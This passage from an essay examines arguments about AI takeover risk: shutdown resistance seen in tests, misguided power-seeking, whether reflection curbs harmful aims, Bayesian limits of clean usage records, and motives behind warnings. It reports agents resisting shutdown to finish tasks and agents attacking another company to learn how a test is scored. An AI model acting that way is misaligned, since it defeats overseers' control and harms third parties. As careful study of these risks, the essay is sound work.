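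However, a narrower version does predict that a model that resists shutdown only to finish its task will stop resisting once it has finished. In the Google DeepMind team's tests, the models always complied when the shutdown request came after they had submitted their answers. The narrow version seems useful for predicting what an agent will do during a task, but it gives much less support to forecasts about what a superhuman AI would do with the world.

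Rejecting instrumental convergence might lower our estimate of the chance that a model has harmful wants, but not to zero. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that a model could seek power out of habit, because training rewarded it or because it belongs to the character the model plays. Such a model might be very good at hacking but very bad at judging whether its plan makes sense, so it could carry out dangerous attacks as part of a takeover attempt that had no hope of succeeding. Taylor expects this danger to arrive earlier than a well-planned attempt, because it doesn't require an AI capable of taking over.

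### Whether a general intelligence would see the absurdity

Archer and Suhendra argue that rogue AI is a contradiction. Their argument depends on the claim that any AI with intelligence general enough to overpower everyone would stop and question a command that led to an absurd end.

The usual reply is that understanding the purpose of a command is different from caring about it. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole knows what the law was meant to achieve, but uses the loophole anyway because the client is paying for a lower tax bill. More intelligence would make the lawyer better at finding loopholes, but there is no obvious reason why it would make the lawyer want the client to pay more tax. Similarly, an AI could know that its plan would horrify its developers and treat their horror only as an obstacle.

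Archer and Suhendra could answer that questioning one's plans isn't optional, because it "is what pursuing a goal in the real world consists of". They could add that a system unable to question its plans would fail at anything as open-ended as taking over the world.

This answer has some force against an AI that takes its instructions too literally, since such an AI would probably get stuck early. It has much less force against an AI that has bad aims and is good at revising its plans. The lawyer can step back and ask whether the whole career is worthwhile, and may conclude that it is. Archer and Suhendra would need to show that anyone who reflects well enough ends up with decent aims, and the existence of thoughtful tyrants makes that doubtful.

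Ability in one area also doesn't guarantee good sense in others. *The bullseye framework* argues that training removes the flaws that hurt a system's performance at its main job and leaves the rest. The chess champion Bobby Fischer, for example, believed wild conspiracy theories that never made him play worse. The essay finds grounds for optimism in this, because an AI that had never practised conquering the planet would probably be bad at it. It also notes that developers may train AI in many of the skills a conqueror would use, such as strategic planning and getting people to do what it wants. If the essay is right, a takeover is less likely to succeed, but an AI could well be brilliant at hacking and still fail to see that its plan is absurd.

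williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, comes close to turning Archer and Suhendra's argument upside down. williawa thinks that current AIs already have somewhat wrong aims, and that they don't scheme largely because they are poor at philosophical reasoning, the kind needed where nobody can run an experiment or write a proof. Making them better at it might help them to work out what they want and pursue it consistently. Archer and Suhendra would expect better reflection to make an AI question a ruinous plan, while williawa would expect it to make the plan more coherent. Researchers could test this on a small scale by giving agents a mildly harmful goal and more or less encouragement to reflect on it, and then counting how many drop the goal and how many pursue it better.

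### What practitioners learn from failures and from knowing the parts

People who work with AI agents every day have evidence that philosophers lack. They have seen agents invent settings and lose track of plans, and an agent that often does this would have trouble carrying out a long secret campaign. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that there is a gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably, and that this gap protects us from a sudden takeover for now, but doesn't expect it to last. These failures are therefore good evidence that today's agents would not succeed at a takeover, weaker evidence about agents two years from now, and hardly any evidence about what either would want.

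Builders may also say that they know how the model works and that it has no mind. Erik Larson, in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher Leibniz. If we enlarged a thinking machine until we could walk around in it as in a mill, we would see only parts pushing other parts and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz meant this as an argument against materialism, but it also shows why inspecting a machine's parts gives poor evidence that it has no mind, since we would see the same kind of thing in a machine that had one.

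Knowing an agent's parts helps more with wants in Gowers's sense. A developer who built a payroll agent knows that it can't send email and remembers nothing from last month, so there are things it couldn't do even if it wanted to. But most application developers didn't help train the model, and its tendencies came from training. Even the people who trained it have to run tests to find out what those tendencies are.

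### What 300 clean sessions can show

We can work out how much a good record should reassure somebody. Suppose a user starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has harmful aims, then has 300 sessions with it in which nothing sinister happens. The 20% is invented, but it isn't unusually high among people who worry. Pinker (2026) reports in a sceptical essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

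If harmful aims would show in a share r of sessions, the chance that a model with such aims gets through all 300 without showing them is q = (1 − r)³⁰⁰. A harmless model always gets through. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance of harmful aims after the clean sessions:

P(harmful | clean) = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8)

| How often harmful aims would show | Chance of 300 clean sessions with such aims (q) | Chance of harmful aims afterwards |
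|---|---|---|
| In 1 session in 100 | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| In 1 session in 10,000 | 97% | 19.5% |
| Only in situations the user never meets | 100% | 20% |

So the same 300 sessions can be very strong evidence or none at all. Their strength also depends on whether the user would notice harmful aims. If the aims showed in one session in 100 but looked like an ordinary bug half the time, the chance that the model had them would fall only to about 5%. Other people's records can help with rare behaviour. A hundred users with 300 clean sessions each would have 30,000 between them, enough to bring the chance down to about 1% even if harmful aims showed only once in 10,000 sessions. But adding users doesn't help if none of them creates the situation in which the aims would show.

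Skorburg gives the example of Waymo, the driverless taxi company. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same roads. Waymo began in suburban Phoenix, where the roads are new and the sunshine is reliable. Its record is excellent evidence of how safely the cars drive on the roads they have driven on, but much weaker evidence of how safely they would drive on a mountain pass in a snowstorm.

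Most people use AI agents in fairly easy conditions. They use current models, usually supervise them, and choose the tasks. The Hugging Face incident began in very different conditions. The hacking test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were accidentally impossible, according to Cheung, and OpenAI set tens of thousands of very persistent agents to work on it. Most of those agents never joined the message board, and a user who gives one agent a solvable problem would probably never see anything like the incident. A user's record of good experiences with agents therefore remains accurate, but it could not have predicted what happened.

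Those conditions may become more common. *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* argues that an AI that runs a whole factory, including hiring, logistics and its own risk assessments, is worth more than one that only gives advice, and that armies will often prefer drones that don't wait for a slow human. If so, people will supervise future systems less than today's. The calculation also covers only the model the user tried. Some of the reassurance carries over to a new model with different training, but nobody knows how much.

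### Users who feel they have met a mind

The same test applies to people with the opposite experience. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for months may feel sure that it has a mind. To judge how strong this evidence is, we need to ask how likely the feeling would be if the chatbot had no mind, and ELIZA gave some users a similar feeling with a few simple tricks. Suppose the user initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot has a mind, and that the feeling would arise 90% of the time if it had one and 60% of the time if it didn't. The feeling should then raise the user's estimate only to about 14% (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54)).

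Having the feeling in 300 conversations wouldn't add much evidence. The chatbot learned from human writing to sound like a person, and if that caused the feeling the first time, it would cause it every time. Sessions without problems have the same weakness, since 300 repairs to the same website are closer to one test than to 300 separate tests.

Even someone who correctly sensed that a model had a mind would not know from that what it wanted. Cheung distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, using human terms to predict what a system will do, from strong anthropomorphism, treating it as human in every respect. Strong anthropomorphism can make people complacent as well as frightened. Somebody who thought of the agents as people might have expected them not to attack another company to learn how a test is scored, because no sensible person would do that.

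### Motives and distance

Many people settle the takeover argument by asking who benefits from the warnings. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suggests that AI companies could use talk of doomsday to win regulations that they can afford to meet and new competitors can't. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the warnings returned to the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public and their products were quickly becoming popular. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that the industry imposed the extinction story on everybody else and that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators on it.

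These motives fit a company better than they fit Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to his post, which is reproduced in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026). *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) reports that he also gave up his stock options shortly before Anthropic was expected to go public. People rarely give up that much money for a warning they don't believe, so his resignation is good evidence that he is sincere. It is weaker evidence that he is right, but it shows that experience building these models can leave someone more frightened.

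People who dismiss the danger have motives too. A firm that sells AI agents would prefer its customers to think of them as tools. Other motives have nothing to do with money. Gowers admits that he avoided reading about extinction risk because he was afraid of what he might then have to do about it, much as he had once done with Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* so that he could go on eating meat. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls assuming that colleagues had good reasons not to worry, but deciding after ten years in the field that the main reasons were cultural and historical, and noting that AI had already been through several cycles of failed hype.

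We should trust people's word less if their motives would probably have led them to say the same thing whether or not it was true, but those motives don't affect whether their arguments are sound. A danger may be real even if a company exaggerates it to sell shares, and a developer who finds talk of takeover bad for business may still be right that it is nonsense.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step away. Its makers know which measurements are unreliable and which problems they worked around, while others mostly see the finished product. If this holds for AI, we should expect developers who build on somebody else's model to be more confident than the people who train it, but that confidence wouldn't show that they know more.

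O'Donovan and colleagues didn't test the prediction, and some laboratory staff have made very confident statements in public. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance is unsure whether it will happen but still has good reason to be alarmed. Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he should be. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million.
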